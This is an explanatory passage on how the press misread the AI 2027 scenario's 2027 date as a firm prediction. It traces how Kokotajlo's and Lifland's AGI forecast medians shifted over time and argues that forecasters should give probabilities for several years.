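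### How readers mistook a most likely year for a prediction

The AI Futures Project had tried to keep readers from taking its scenario, AI 2027, as a firm prediction, but many remembered the year in the title. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, which accompanied the launch in April 2025, said that 2027 was Kokotajlo's most likely year and that other members of the team expected things to take longer. It suggested treating the scenario as a fast one, at about the 80th percentile for speed.

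The newspapers that later reported a change of mind had mostly compared 2027 with the date the group's new model produced when every input was set to its median value. The AI Futures Project explained in January 2026 that this date can differ significantly from both the model's median and its mode. Some reports also attributed to Kokotajlo a date that the website had calculated from Lifland's inputs. The *Guardian* reported in its headline that a leading expert had delayed the timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity".

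The history of forecasters' medians in the same clarification shows that small changes in the underlying probabilities can move a median a long way. In 2018, Kokotajlo gave a 30 per cent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040, which Lifland estimates meant a median of about 2070. By early 2020, the chance by 2040 had risen 10 percentage points to 40 per cent, and the estimated median had moved about 20 years earlier, to 2050.

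Lifland's record is similar. In 2021, he roughly shared Karnofsky's view that the chance was more than 10 per cent by 2036 and 50 per cent by 2060. In July 2022, after AI had done better than he expected on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, he gave about 20 per cent by 2036 and a median of about 2050. For someone deciding whether to begin a ten-year project, the higher chance by 2036 was more useful to know than the earlier median.

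The clarification opens with what the group had believed in April 2025 and still believed: AGI and superintelligence might come soon, people should prepare for that, and nobody could confidently name the year. This is close to Karnofsky's 2016 position without the number, and it stayed the same while the headline dates changed. But a student could not use it to decide whether to begin a five-year doctorate. The student would need to know how likely the event in question is to happen before the doctorate ends. A forecaster can supply that by naming the event and giving probabilities for several years instead of one.
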